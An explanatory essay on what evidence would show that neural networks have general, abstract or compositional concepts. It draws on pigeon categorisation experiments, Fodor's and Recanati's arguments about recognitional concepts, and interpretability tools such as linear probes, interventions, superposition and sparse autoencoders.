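# What behaviour would show that a learned AI system has general or compositional concepts

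## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A concept is a representation of something that a system can reuse in many thoughts or computations. People use the same concept of a bridge when they recognise the Golden Gate, plan a walk that crosses a river, or wonder whether a fallen log would hold them. Artificial neural networks, programs that learn tasks from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, now do many things that people do with concepts. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether this means the networks have concepts too, and about what evidence would settle the question.

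A network that gives each photograph one label from a fixed list may label nearly every picture of a bridge "bridge". Further tests are needed to show that it has the concept of a bridge. One is whether it also recognises bridges in drawings, or kinds of bridge that were missing from its training pictures. Another is whether it withholds the label from a pier, which looks much like a bridge but stops halfway across the water. A third is whether it can express the difference between a boat under a bridge and a bridge on a boat, which a network with a fixed list of labels cannot do. A network might pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

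### General, abstract and compositional

Success on many different bridges shows that the network's response is general, meaning that it responds in the same way to many instances. A response is abstract if it depends on something beyond surface similarity, as it would if the network accepted a log across a stream as a bridge and rejected the pier. A system is compositional if it builds new contents from reusable parts, so that it can combine whatever it has for "bridge", "boat" and "under" in arrangements it has never encountered.

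Ants show how a response can be general without being abstract. Workers of one harvester ant species carry any dead nestmate out to the refuse pile, but they are responding to a narrow set of chemicals that decaying bodies give off. They will also carry out a live nestmate daubed with one of these chemicals, oleic acid. *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (Allen and Hauser, 1991) uses this case to distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. The ants recognise dead nestmates, but not *as* dead nestmates. Similarly, a person can learn to sort distributors from other car engine parts purely by shape, without knowing what a distributor does. Someone who knows its function can also accept one with an odd shape and reject a lookalike.

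Allen and Hauser propose two behavioural signs of an abstract concept. An animal that has one should be able to pick up information through various senses and use it in a range of situations, and it should be able to change what it takes as evidence for an instance of the concept. For example, doctors stopped treating a missing pulse as proof of death once resuscitation became possible. The second sign is hard for the photograph network to show, because its response to arches and cables doesn't change after training unless someone retrains it.

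Image classifiers rely on surface cues, though opinion has shifted on which ones. An influential experiment had suggested that they rely mainly on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found flaws in that experiment and instead removed one kind of cue at a time. Smoothing away texture left a standard network with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting the pictures into a fine grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys small-scale shape, left it with 28%, while people kept 76%. Better training raised the same type of network to 62%, so the weakness is not built into the network's design. Models can also rely on context. *SpurLens* (2025), a study of misleading cues in models that take in both pictures and text, found that the strongest such cue for "dam" was a bridge in the picture for all five models, with accuracy gaps of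 12 to 36 percentage points.

Compositionality is a further, separate property. A system that combines "red" and "square" into "red square" builds new contents from parts, but both parts are closely tied to how things look. Conversely, a network could respond to anything that carries a path over an obstacle, whatever it looks like, and be unable to combine that response with anything else.

### Concept, conception and the different uses of the word

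The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses "concept" for the representation a thinker uses to think about something, and "conception", a term from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, for the body of information the thinker stores about it. An engineer and a six-year-old can both think about bridges, though the engineer knows about load and fatigue and the child knows that cars go over them. Psychologists had looked for a single kind of information behind each concept, trying definitions, typical features, remembered examples and small theories. They had to draw this distinction when experiments showed that people use different kinds on different occasions.

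The difference between a concept and a conception affects how we interpret errors. Someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles is still thinking about arthritis, but is wrong about it. Similarly, a network that labels a pier "bridge" might lack the concept of a bridge, or might have the concept but a poor conception of it, and the wrong label does not show which. Correct output can also be hard to interpret. A language model, which is a network that learns to continue text, may produce pages of correct facts about bridges, as we would expect from a system with a rich conception of them. That leaves open whether it produces those facts using a single reusable representation of bridges.

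Researchers in different fields also use different standards for what counts as a concept. People who study animals often say that an animal has a concept if its behaviour generalises across a category, or if it can learn an abstract relation such as same and different. The photograph network may already meet that standard. Psychologists and philosophers usually require a representation that can be used in thinking, and many philosophers add that it must recombine freely with others (the generality constraint). On this view, sorting into categories is not enough. English speakers, for example, hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that they can do so without having any representation of /r/ that they could use in deliberate thought.

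Other philosophers hold that a concept is an ability, not a representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Computer scientists who try to explain image classifiers use the word more loosely. According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), they most often mean any notion that natural language can describe, such as "fluffy ear", and so far they have treated these notions as only vaguely related to one another.

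Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. In *Concepts*, Khalidi (2023) lists five questions: what sort of thing a concept is, what makes it a concept of one thing rather than another, how thinkers acquire it, what it takes to have it, and what happens when a thinker uses it on a particular occasion. The dispute about networks is mostly over the fourth. On that question, Khalidi distinguishes minimalists, who require an ability to discriminate and some ability to combine, from intellectualists, who require language and higher cognition. A minimalist and an intellectualist could agree on every fact about the bridge network and still disagree about whether it has the concept.

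### Performance, competence and the giant table

Even after we fix what counts as having general or compositional concepts, correct output may not show that a system has them, because performance can differ from competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student may perform well by cheating, or fail because of anxiety despite being competent.

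There are examples of both in neural networks. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) examined classifiers that labelled pictures of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". When these classifiers correctly label a hummingbird at a feeder, that is therefore weak evidence that the bird contributed to the label. Millière and Rathkopf describe the opposite case, in a test of whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The question also required the models to judge grammar explicitly, and their failure to do that hid their sensitivity to it.

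The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave an extreme example of the gap between output and capacity. The number of strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is very large but finite. In Block's example, a large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible. A simple machine stores these strings. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and outputs its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, and the process continues for the hour. The machine's replies are sensible whatever the interrogator types, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

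Block argues that the same method works for sight. If eyes delivered pictures made of black and white dots, the number of possible pictures would also be finite, and a table could hold a response to each. So one can imagine a table that pairs every possible photograph with the right label. It would identify every bridge correctly using only a separate entry for each photograph, with nothing in it that represents bridges.

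Block argues that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence *is*. He is replying to the objection that no such machine could exist. He puts the number of hour-long conversations at around 10<sup>1500</sup>, more than the number of particles in the universe. The same problem arises with pictures, since there are about 10<sup>236</sup> possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 dots. Ben-Yami raises a different objection in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreeing that the machine lacks intelligence but arguing that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

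Even if Block's argument shows that perfect output does not guarantee the capacity, it does not show that output is poor evidence in a real network, whose storage is too limited for a complete table. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind, since they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model might still pass a test by combining a partial table with shortcuts that happen to work on that test. Block himself suggested that such a hybrid might do as well in conversation as most people. Tests with carefully chosen new cases can expose some shortcuts, and the other way to check is to examine the system's internal workings.

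### Vectors, directions, probes and interventions

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. That list is the layer's activation vector for the input. Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an invented layer with two is enough to show how researchers study them. Suppose it gives these vectors for four photographs:

| Photograph | Activation vector | First number minus second | First number plus second |
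|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge over a road | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Suspension bridge over a river | (6, 4) | 2 | 10 |
| Street | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 |
| Lake | (3, 5) | −2 | 8 |

Neither number alone separates the bridges from the other scenes. The first number, for example, is 2 for the footbridge, 3 for the lake and 6 for the suspension bridge. But the first number minus the second is positive for both bridges and negative for both other scenes. If the vectors are plotted as points on paper, this difference grows down and to the right. A direction is a line like this through the space of activation vectors, along which a property may be encoded. The sum of the two numbers grows along another direction, up and to the right, and separates the pictures with water from those without. The two numbers therefore encode two properties, each of which depends on both numbers.

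Nobody reads such directions off by eye when there are thousands of numbers. Researchers collect activation vectors for many inputs, label each input for the property of interest, and train a simple classifier on the result, called a probe. For the invented layer, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as its two numbers, a linear probe answers "bridge" whenever

$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b > 0,$$

and training consists in finding values of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ that give the right answers. Here $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$ will do. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version as a tool for studying intermediate layers, and found that the classes a network had to distinguish became easier to separate the deeper they probed. Researchers like their probes simple for a reason that *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records: a more complex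 one may pick out features that the network itself never uses.

A simple probe does not remove that risk. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish an internal state that carries information, one that carries it in a usable format, and one that the system uses. For example, an experimenter might easily read the texture of a maze's walls from a rat's brain states, even though the rat doesn't use those states to find its food.

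Researchers test whether a network uses what a probe finds with an intervention, in which they change the activation vector and see how the output changes. In the invented layer, adding (2, −2) to the street's vector gives (3, 1). The difference goes from −2 to 2, the value for a bridge, while the sum stays at 4, so the water reading is unchanged. The later layers then run on the altered vector. If the label switches from "street" to "bridge", those layers respond to the direction. If the label stays the same, the probe may have found something that the network contains but does not use.

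Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did a simple version of this on a network that labels scenes. In a layer of 512 units, each of which responds to some visual pattern, they turned off four that respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees by forcing their output to zero. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% (chance is 50%). Turning off the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5% but barely changed accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene. This shows that the network relied on those units to recognise ski resorts, but it doesn't settle whether such reliance amounts to having a concept of snow. Even evidence this direct is uncommon for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that behavioural tests still dominate for every cognitive capability it reviewed.

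There are five main views of what it takes to have a concept. The first is that having a concept means being able to recognise instances of it. The second requires a feature, which is a property that a network encodes internally, usually as a direction. Researchers now often search for features with tools called sparse autoencoders. The third view requires concepts to combine freely, and the fourth is based on the use of an idea across many tasks. The fifth is that vectors can themselves be compositional concepts if they occupy the right places in a vector space. The views differ on whether success on new combinations shows compositional concepts, what anyone can infer from a representation with thousands of dimensions, and whether the parts that researchers find inside a network produce its behaviour.

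## The view that a concept is an ability to recognise instances

On the simplest account, having a concept is being able to tell its instances from everything else. A child has the concept of a dog if she can pick out dogs, and the photograph network has the concept of a bridge if it can pick out bridges. Defenders usually apply the account only to some concepts, since nobody can pick out instances of *and*. They also usually treat recognition as one requirement among several. In this more careful sense, a concept is recognitional if having it partly consists in being able to recognise its instances in normal conditions.

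Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so WATER is the concept of water. WATER and RED are candidates for recognitional concepts. If RED is one, a colour-blind person may be unable to have it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor complained in *Having Concepts* (2004) that cognitive psychologists routinely treated sorting as the test of having a concept, without defending that assumption. He rejected the whole approach, mainly because of how concepts combine.

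### The case for recognition

A definition explains a word using other words. A dictionary may describe water as the clear liquid in rivers and rain, but a reader who had never encountered any of these would learn only how the words relate to each other. Someone who can recognise water has a connection with water itself. When she thinks there is water in the cellar, we can say what her thought is about partly by pointing to the stuff she would identify as water.

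This view also makes it easier to explain how people learn concepts. A parent points to a picture, asks "What is it?", and praises or corrects the answer. The child needs no definition to begin with, and the parent needn't be able to give one. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reviews evidence that both pigeons and people learn object categories partly from their errors. An image classifier learns in broadly the same way. Each wrong label leads to small changes that make the right label more likely next time.

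The account also yields a simple test. In 1950 the psychologists Keller and Schoenfeld proposed that the essence of concepts is "generalization within classes and discrimination between classes". *Conceptualization in pigeons* (Wasserman, 2016) explains why a test based on this definition needs further conditions. An animal that gives one response to a dozen photographs of cars and another to a dozen photographs of chairs might have memorised all 24, so the test has to include cars and chairs that the animal has never seen. If the animal can't tell the new cars from the old ones, it succeeds only because it hasn't noticed a difference, so the new instances must also be visibly different from the old. The test doesn't require language, so experimenters can give it to animals and machines as well as to people.

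### Pigeons that sorted photographs of people

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland gave pigeons a test of this kind, which Huber describes in *Visual Categorization in Pigeons*. In each session a bird saw 40 slides with at least one person in them and 40 with none, in a mixed order. Pecking sometimes brought food when a slide showed a person, but never when it didn't. The people appeared alone or in groups, clothed or naked, standing, sitting or lying down, and in different parts of the picture and different light. The birds saw more than 1,200 slides in all.

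The pigeons soon pecked often at slides that showed people and less often at the others, and they also responded correctly to new pictures. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recalled that the birds had learned "rapidly and well". The original experimenters found no trivial cue, such as colour, that could explain the result, and they concluded that the pigeons already had a general concept of a human being before the experiment.

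Later experiments measured how far such learning carries over to new pictures. In one, pigeons looked at a photograph of a cat, a flower, a car or a chair and then pecked one of four keys, so that guessing would give 25% correct. After training on ten photographs of each kind, they averaged 81% on those photographs and 64% on new ones. In another, Wasserman reports, three groups of birds had the same number of trials a day but saw different numbers of pictures:

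| Training pictures per category | Average days to reach 70% correct | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 27% |
| 4 | 11 | 45% |
| 12 | 22 | 62% |

Birds that saw one picture of each kind learned fastest but were then almost at chance with new pictures. Those that saw twelve of each took nearly four times as long, but what they learned applied much more widely. Pigeons could learn even when no picture appeared twice. Four birds shown snapshots from a library of 2,000 rose from chance to about 70% correct.

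### Recognition or resemblance to remembered pictures

All of this could happen if pigeons simply remembered pictures. A bird could store each picture it sees, along with what it did and whether food followed, and respond to a new picture by doing whatever worked for the most similar stored ones. Chase and Heinemann, in *Exemplar Memory and Discrimination*, built a computer model of pigeon learning on this principle. Nothing in such a memory represents people or cars in general. Yet a bird that relied on it would do somewhat worse on new pictures than on old ones, as real pigeons do. It would also do better after seeing more examples, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close match. It could even learn from pictures that never repeat, if it stored each one after a single viewing.

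Pigeons can memorise a large number of individual pictures. Vaughan and Greene divided slides arbitrarily into rewarded and unrewarded ones, so that no concept could help. The birds learned 160 pairs and could still tell the rewarded slides from the unrewarded ones two years later. Greene also tried to teach pigeons to peck at the first showing of a scene and not at its repetition, using two photographs taken in quick succession. The birds seemed to learn this, but their performance fell when she swapped the order of the photographs, which should not have affected a bird with a concept of repetition. They had been relying largely on tiny differences between the photographs.

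Greene also repeated the people experiment and found that the birds' pecking depended partly on irrelevant background details. Huber therefore considers the 1964 interpretation premature. The birds' correct responses to new pictures show that they had not just memorised the training set, but not what they used instead.

Soto and Wasserman, however, describe an experiment that tested whether birds were responding to people or to backgrounds, by pasting people into scenes that had previously contained none. Birds that had earned food by pecking at pictures of people went on pecking at these pictures, even when the person was unfamiliar and the background had always meant no food. For these birds, at least, the people mattered more than the backgrounds. Birds that had earned food by pecking at scenes without people showed no clear preference.

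Soto and Wasserman also review a result that goes beyond sorting. After pigeons learn to give the same response to two kinds of object that look quite different, new training with one kind carries over to the other. Soto and Wasserman take this as a sign that the birds have formed a single representation of both kinds, which would be closer to a concept than a pecking habit is because it could be reused. However, the same transfer occurs with arbitrary sets of dissimilar pictures, so the birds may represent the pictures only as those that go with a particular key.

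A defender of the recognitional account could accept all this and reply that remembering many pictures is one way of being able to recognise people. But it is still hard to say what the bird recognises. Fodor imagines a world in which dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone there with the concept BARKER but not DOG could sort dogs from everything else perfectly. We could find out which concept she was using by testing her on a silent dog or a barking cat, much as the pictures with pasted-in people tested whether the bird was responding to people or to backgrounds.

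Fodor argues that even unlimited testing could not always settle which concept someone has. Every possible triangle is a closed figure with three sides, so sorting by angles and sorting by sides always give the same result, although the concepts seem to differ. He concludes that only sorting *according to a concept* shows that someone has it, which is circular as an explanation of what having the concept is. This is a serious problem for defining concepts by sorting alone. It is less serious for the view that recognition is only part of having certain concepts, because someone who holds that view can use something else, such as the inferences a thinker draws, to distinguish TRIANGLE from CLOSED THREE-SIDED FIGURE.

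### Fodor's argument from combination

Fodor's better-known argument starts from the way thoughts are built. People can think indefinitely many thoughts, and anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a fact that Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had earlier used against neural network models of the mind. The usual explanation is that thoughts have concepts as parts, and that what a thought means depends on its parts and their arrangement. Fodor regards this explanation as non-negotiable, so any account of concepts has to be compatible with it. He then argues as follows:

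1. Whatever is essential to a concept must carry over to the complex concepts that contain it.
2. The ability to recognise instances does not carry over in this way.
3. So the ability to recognise instances is not essential to any concept.

He requires essential properties to carry over because otherwise a thinker might have a complex concept without its parts. Suppose having RED required meeting conditions A, B and C, while having RED APPLE required A, B, E, F and G. Someone could then meet every condition for RED APPLE but fail C, and so have RED APPLE without having RED. It would then make no sense to say that RED is part of RED APPLE.

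The concept PET FISH shows why the abilities to recognise pets and to recognise fish don't combine into an ability to recognise pet fish. Suppose a system has one detector that scores how closely an animal resembles a typical pet, and another that scores how closely it resembles a typical fish. Typical pets are cats and dogs, and typical fish are more like cod and trout. The numbers below are invented, and the last column gives the answer we want for PET FISH.

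| Animal | Pet score | Fish score | Pet × fish | Correct pet-fish score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Trout | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Goldfish | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Axolotl | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the two scores gives the goldfish 0.12, although it is about as good an example of a pet fish as there is. Taking the average or the smaller score would also give too low a result, because neither can be higher than the larger score, and the correct answer is well above both scores. The axolotl, an aquatic salamander that some people keep in tanks, has the same two scores as the goldfish but isn't a fish. No formula that uses only these two scores can be right about both animals, because it gives both the same result.

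Two detectors that gave only yes or no answers, and were always right, would combine perfectly well. A goldfish in a bowl is an untypical pet and an untypical fish, but it is definitely both, so the two detectors would correctly identify it as a pet fish. Fodor answers this objection by arguing that no real thinker has such detectors. Some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and others may look so much like cats that nobody could tell. If having the concept DOG meant being able to distinguish every dog from everything else, nobody would have it. Having a concept can reasonably require only the ability to recognise good instances in favourable conditions, and neither good instances nor favourable conditions combine in a regular way. Fodor illustrates the problem with conditions using an invented species, the Night-Flying Bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers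 at night, but the best way to recognise this bird might be by a song it sings after dark.

Experiments on how people combine categories support the claim that good instances don't combine neatly. *Compositionality and Concepts* (2017), by the psychologist James Hampton, describes an experiment in which 36 people judged whether each of 43 activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later they judged which were sports that are games, or games that are sports. Logically, an activity should qualify only if it is both. Yet people accepted 54% of the activities they had called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports. They rejected activities they had placed in both categories only 11% of the time.

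Hampton explains this by supposing that people pool typical features. Suppose sports have three typical features and games have three others, and an activity needs two of a category's three features to belong to it. The combined category would have all six features and might require four. An activity with all three sport features and one game feature would then count as a sport that is a game, but not as a game. People also add features that belong to neither part. They describe pets that are birds as living in cages and talking, which they don't say of pets or birds in general. Similar knowledge about pet fish would help people recognise a goldfish, but they couldn't work it out from separate scores for how well something fits "pet" and "fish".

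Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore inferred from such cases that bundles of typical features cannot be concepts, because concepts must combine and these bundles don't. Hampton concludes instead that the meanings of a phrase's parts and the way they fit together do not always determine the phrase's meaning. Either way, the claim that recognitional abilities do not carry over to combinations looks secure. If Fodor's argument fails, it is probably because he requires everything essential to a concept to carry over.

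### Recanati's reply

Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, argues against that requirement. He agrees that complex concepts have simpler ones as parts and that recognitional abilities do not combine as Fodor wants, but he denies that this prevents those abilities from being essential to some concepts. He attributes Fodor's mistake to an ambiguity in the idea of a property "carrying over".

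Suppose that having the concept WATER requires being able to recognise water. Anyone who has the concept WATER TANK also has WATER, which is one of its parts, and so can recognise water. Recanati calls this simple inheritance. Compositional inheritance is much more demanding, because it would also require an ability to recognise water tanks that depends on the ability to recognise water. People who have WATER TANK may be unable to recognise water tanks, and those who can may not rely on their ability to recognise water. For example, someone who identifies rooftop tanks by their shape may never see the water inside.

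Simple inheritance is enough to answer Fodor's worry about RED APPLE. If having RED requires A, B and C, and RED is part of RED APPLE, then having RED APPLE also requires A, B and C, whatever else it requires. The reference of WATER TANK still depends on the reference of its parts, so someone can use the concept to think about water tanks without being able to recognise one.

Fodor's later version of the argument, in *Having Concepts*, goes in the other direction, from the parts to the whole. He points out that being able to sort pets and being able to sort fish do not guarantee being able to sort pet fish. If having PET FISH required that last ability, someone could have both PET and FISH and still be unable to think about pet fish, which would leave the systematicity of thought unexplained. But this assumes that having a complex concept requires being able to recognise its instances. On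 Recanati's account, having PET FISH requires only having PET and FISH, with whatever abilities those involve, and being able to combine them.

Fodor also defended his view by suggesting that, unless everything essential to a concept has to combine, it is a mere stipulation that complex concepts inherit the essential properties of their parts. Recanati answers that no stipulation is needed, because the inheritance follows from the simpler concepts being parts of the complex one.

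Fodor's requirement is therefore the doubtful step in his argument. If "carry over" means simple inheritance, the requirement is correct, but recognitional abilities meet it. If it means compositional inheritance, recognitional abilities don't meet it, but the productivity and systematicity of thought are no reason to think they must. The argument does refute the stronger view that *every* concept, simple or complex, is an ability to recognise its instances.

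### Is the notion itself confused?

Dahlgrün (2010), in *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions*, thinks that Fodor's attacks rest on fallacies, but also that the notion of a recognitional concept does not amount to even a potentially sensible theory of concepts and that philosophers should abandon it. He separates this notion from that of a perceptually based concept, which defines concept empiricism, though the two are easily confused. Saying that someone thinks about water using stored sights and tastes describes what her concept is made of, not whether she can reliably identify water.

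This is a strong objection if recognition is supposed to tell us what concepts *are*. We also don't need recognition to connect concepts with the world. Someone who can't tell a viola from a violin can still wonder which costs more. For Fodor, having the concept DOG means being able to think about dogs as such. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he held that simple concepts get their content from "informational" relations to things in the environment, whatever their owner can recognise. But his account gives an experimenter no obvious way to find out whether a pigeon or a network can think about dogs as such. Even someone who agrees with Fodor about what concepts are may have to use recognition as evidence.

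### Recognition in a trained classifier

A classifier that correctly labels new and visibly different bridges meets one plausible requirement for having the concept BRIDGE. A tester can strengthen this evidence by separating bridges from the things that usually appear with them, for example by showing a bridge across a dry gully and a river with no bridge. Experimenters did something similar with the pigeons when they pasted people into scenes that the birds had learned to associate with the opposite outcome. The classifiers that labelled bees at a feeder "hummingbird" would do badly on a test like this.

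The tester also has to decide beforehand what counts as normal conditions for a network. For a person recognising a bridge, daylight and a clear view are enough. The obvious choice for a network, photographs like the ones it learned from, would mean that failing to recognise a sketch of a bridge did not count against it, and almost any mistake could be excused in the same way. Language models that handle only text raise a different problem, because if having the concept WATER requires being able to recognise water itself, they lack it however well they write about rivers. A defender of the view could count the ability to recognise descriptions of water instead, but that is an ability to sort text, not to recognise water.

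Recognition does not explain combination in either case. A network that accurately scores pictures for "boat" and "bridge" can indicate that a picture probably contains both, but its scores would be the same for a boat under a bridge and a bridge on a boat. Recanati's reply to Fodor does not solve this problem, because it concerns thinkers who can already combine their concepts and shows only that some of those concepts may involve recognition. The network would also need a representation of bridges that its other computations could use, and a way to record how the bridge and the boat are related. The most obvious place to look for such a representation is in the parts of the network that respond to bridges.

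## The view that features inside a network are its concepts

If a network labels bridges correctly, something inside it must differ between pictures with bridges and pictures without them. On the view that features are concepts, a network has the concept of a bridge if one internal feature is active for bridges however the input presents them, and if later layers use that feature. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) defend a version of this view for language models in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Their argument relies on features that researchers have found in these models by starting from a hypothesis about how networks store information.

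### Features as directions

In the invented layer described earlier, the vector for the suspension bridge over a river, (6, 4), is the bridge direction, (1, −1), plus five times the water direction, (1, 1). According to the linear representation hypothesis, real activation vectors are also sums of this kind. Each feature has its own direction, and the more strongly the feature is present, the larger the multiple of that direction in the sum.

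Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that people use the name for two different claims. One is about how the network writes features into the vector. If $z_i(\ell)$ is the strength of feature $i$ in a text $\ell$, and $a_i$ is that feature's direction, then the activation vector is

$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i .$$

The other claim is that a simple weighted sum of the vector's numbers can read each feature back out:

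$$b_i \cdot f(\ell) \approx z_i(\ell).$$

The next layer can easily use a feature that a weighted sum can read, because each of its units starts by computing a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. Researchers can read such a feature with a linear probe, which also computes a weighted sum. The reading direction $b_i$ can differ from the writing direction $a_i$, so the direction a probe finds is not always the right one to shift activations along in an intervention.

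Early evidence for the hypothesis came from networks that represent each word as a vector. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as we would expect if the step from male to female were the same for royalty as for everyone else. The match is often poor, though. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such patterns in Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and at first found mostly noise. The step from Austria to Vienna, for example, did not match the step from Switzerland to Bern, partly because one prominent direction in the model encodes word length and "Switzerland" is a long word. Removing directions unrelated to meaning made the patterns much clearer.

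### How a layer can hold more features than dimensions

A layer with two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles. A language model's layer has thousands of dimensions, but the model seems to need features for far more people, places, and topics than that. It could represent them by superposition, which means giving these features directions that overlap slightly.

Suppose a layer of two numbers stores three features, A, B and C, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. The reading for each feature is the sum of the layer's two numbers, weighted by the coordinates of that feature's direction.

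| Features present | Activation vector | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, B and C get false readings of −0.5. This is interference, and a network can remove it by turning negative readings into zero, as many networks do between layers. With A and B present, the same step leaves only A and B, though at half strength. With all three present, the directions cancel and the layer can't distinguish this case from one with no features. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once and the network removes negative readings. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that a network without any such step does best to keep as many features as it has dimensions and discard the rest.

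Overlap is much less of a problem in higher dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are typically about half a degree away from a right angle. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to read them all by weighted sums to within a fixed error. This number doubles when the total number of features grows from a million to a trillion, and quadruples when the number present at once doubles. The proof uses directions that overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest tolerable error, so that even $k$ features together interfere by less than $\epsilon$.

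Some popular estimates of the effect are too high. Beckmann and Queloz quote an estimate that 100 dimensions could easily hold 100,000 directions, with every pair within two degrees of a right angle. But with that many directions, at least one pair must be more than five degrees off.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If features overlap in this way, a single unit will respond to many unrelated things, and researchers cannot find the features by examining units one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They ran text through the model, collected activation vectors from its middle layer, and trained the autoencoder to rewrite each vector $x$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ from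 a long list:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how active feature $i$ is, and it is never negative. Training adjusts the directions $d_i$, the weights $w_i$ and the constants $b$ and $c_i$ to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over all the vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

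The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rewritten one. The second is a penalty for using features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the vector, since its list has far more entries than the vector has numbers. With it, the sum of the two terms is usually smallest when the autoencoder describes each vector with a few well-chosen directions. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every activity tiny and every direction very long.

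Researchers don't choose the autoencoder's features in advance. They name each one afterwards, usually by reading the texts that activate it most. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for each token (a word or part of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's vectors. Most features in the smallest autoencoder did not closely match any single unit in the earlier layers. For 82% of them, the best-matching unit had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

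The autoencoders' lists of features were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. The lists also depended on the autoencoder's size. One San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder became eleven narrower ones in the largest, so a network may not have one definite list of features.

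### Beckmann and Queloz's case

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. A concept connects the different ways one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge may appear as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", in a Japanese guidebook, or in a photograph taken in fog, and someone with the concept can treat all of these as the same bridge. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a feature makes these connections in a language model, and they call the result conceptual understanding.

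They also explain why a model that learns only to predict the next token would develop such features. Many different descriptions of the bridge have similar continuations, so a single internal state for all of them makes prediction easier. Whether the model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge depends on whether this improves its predictions. Later layers can then connect the feature to others. An active "cat" feature, for example, can activate features for "mammal" and "furriness", much as a person who has the concept of a bachelor can infer that a bachelor is unmarried.

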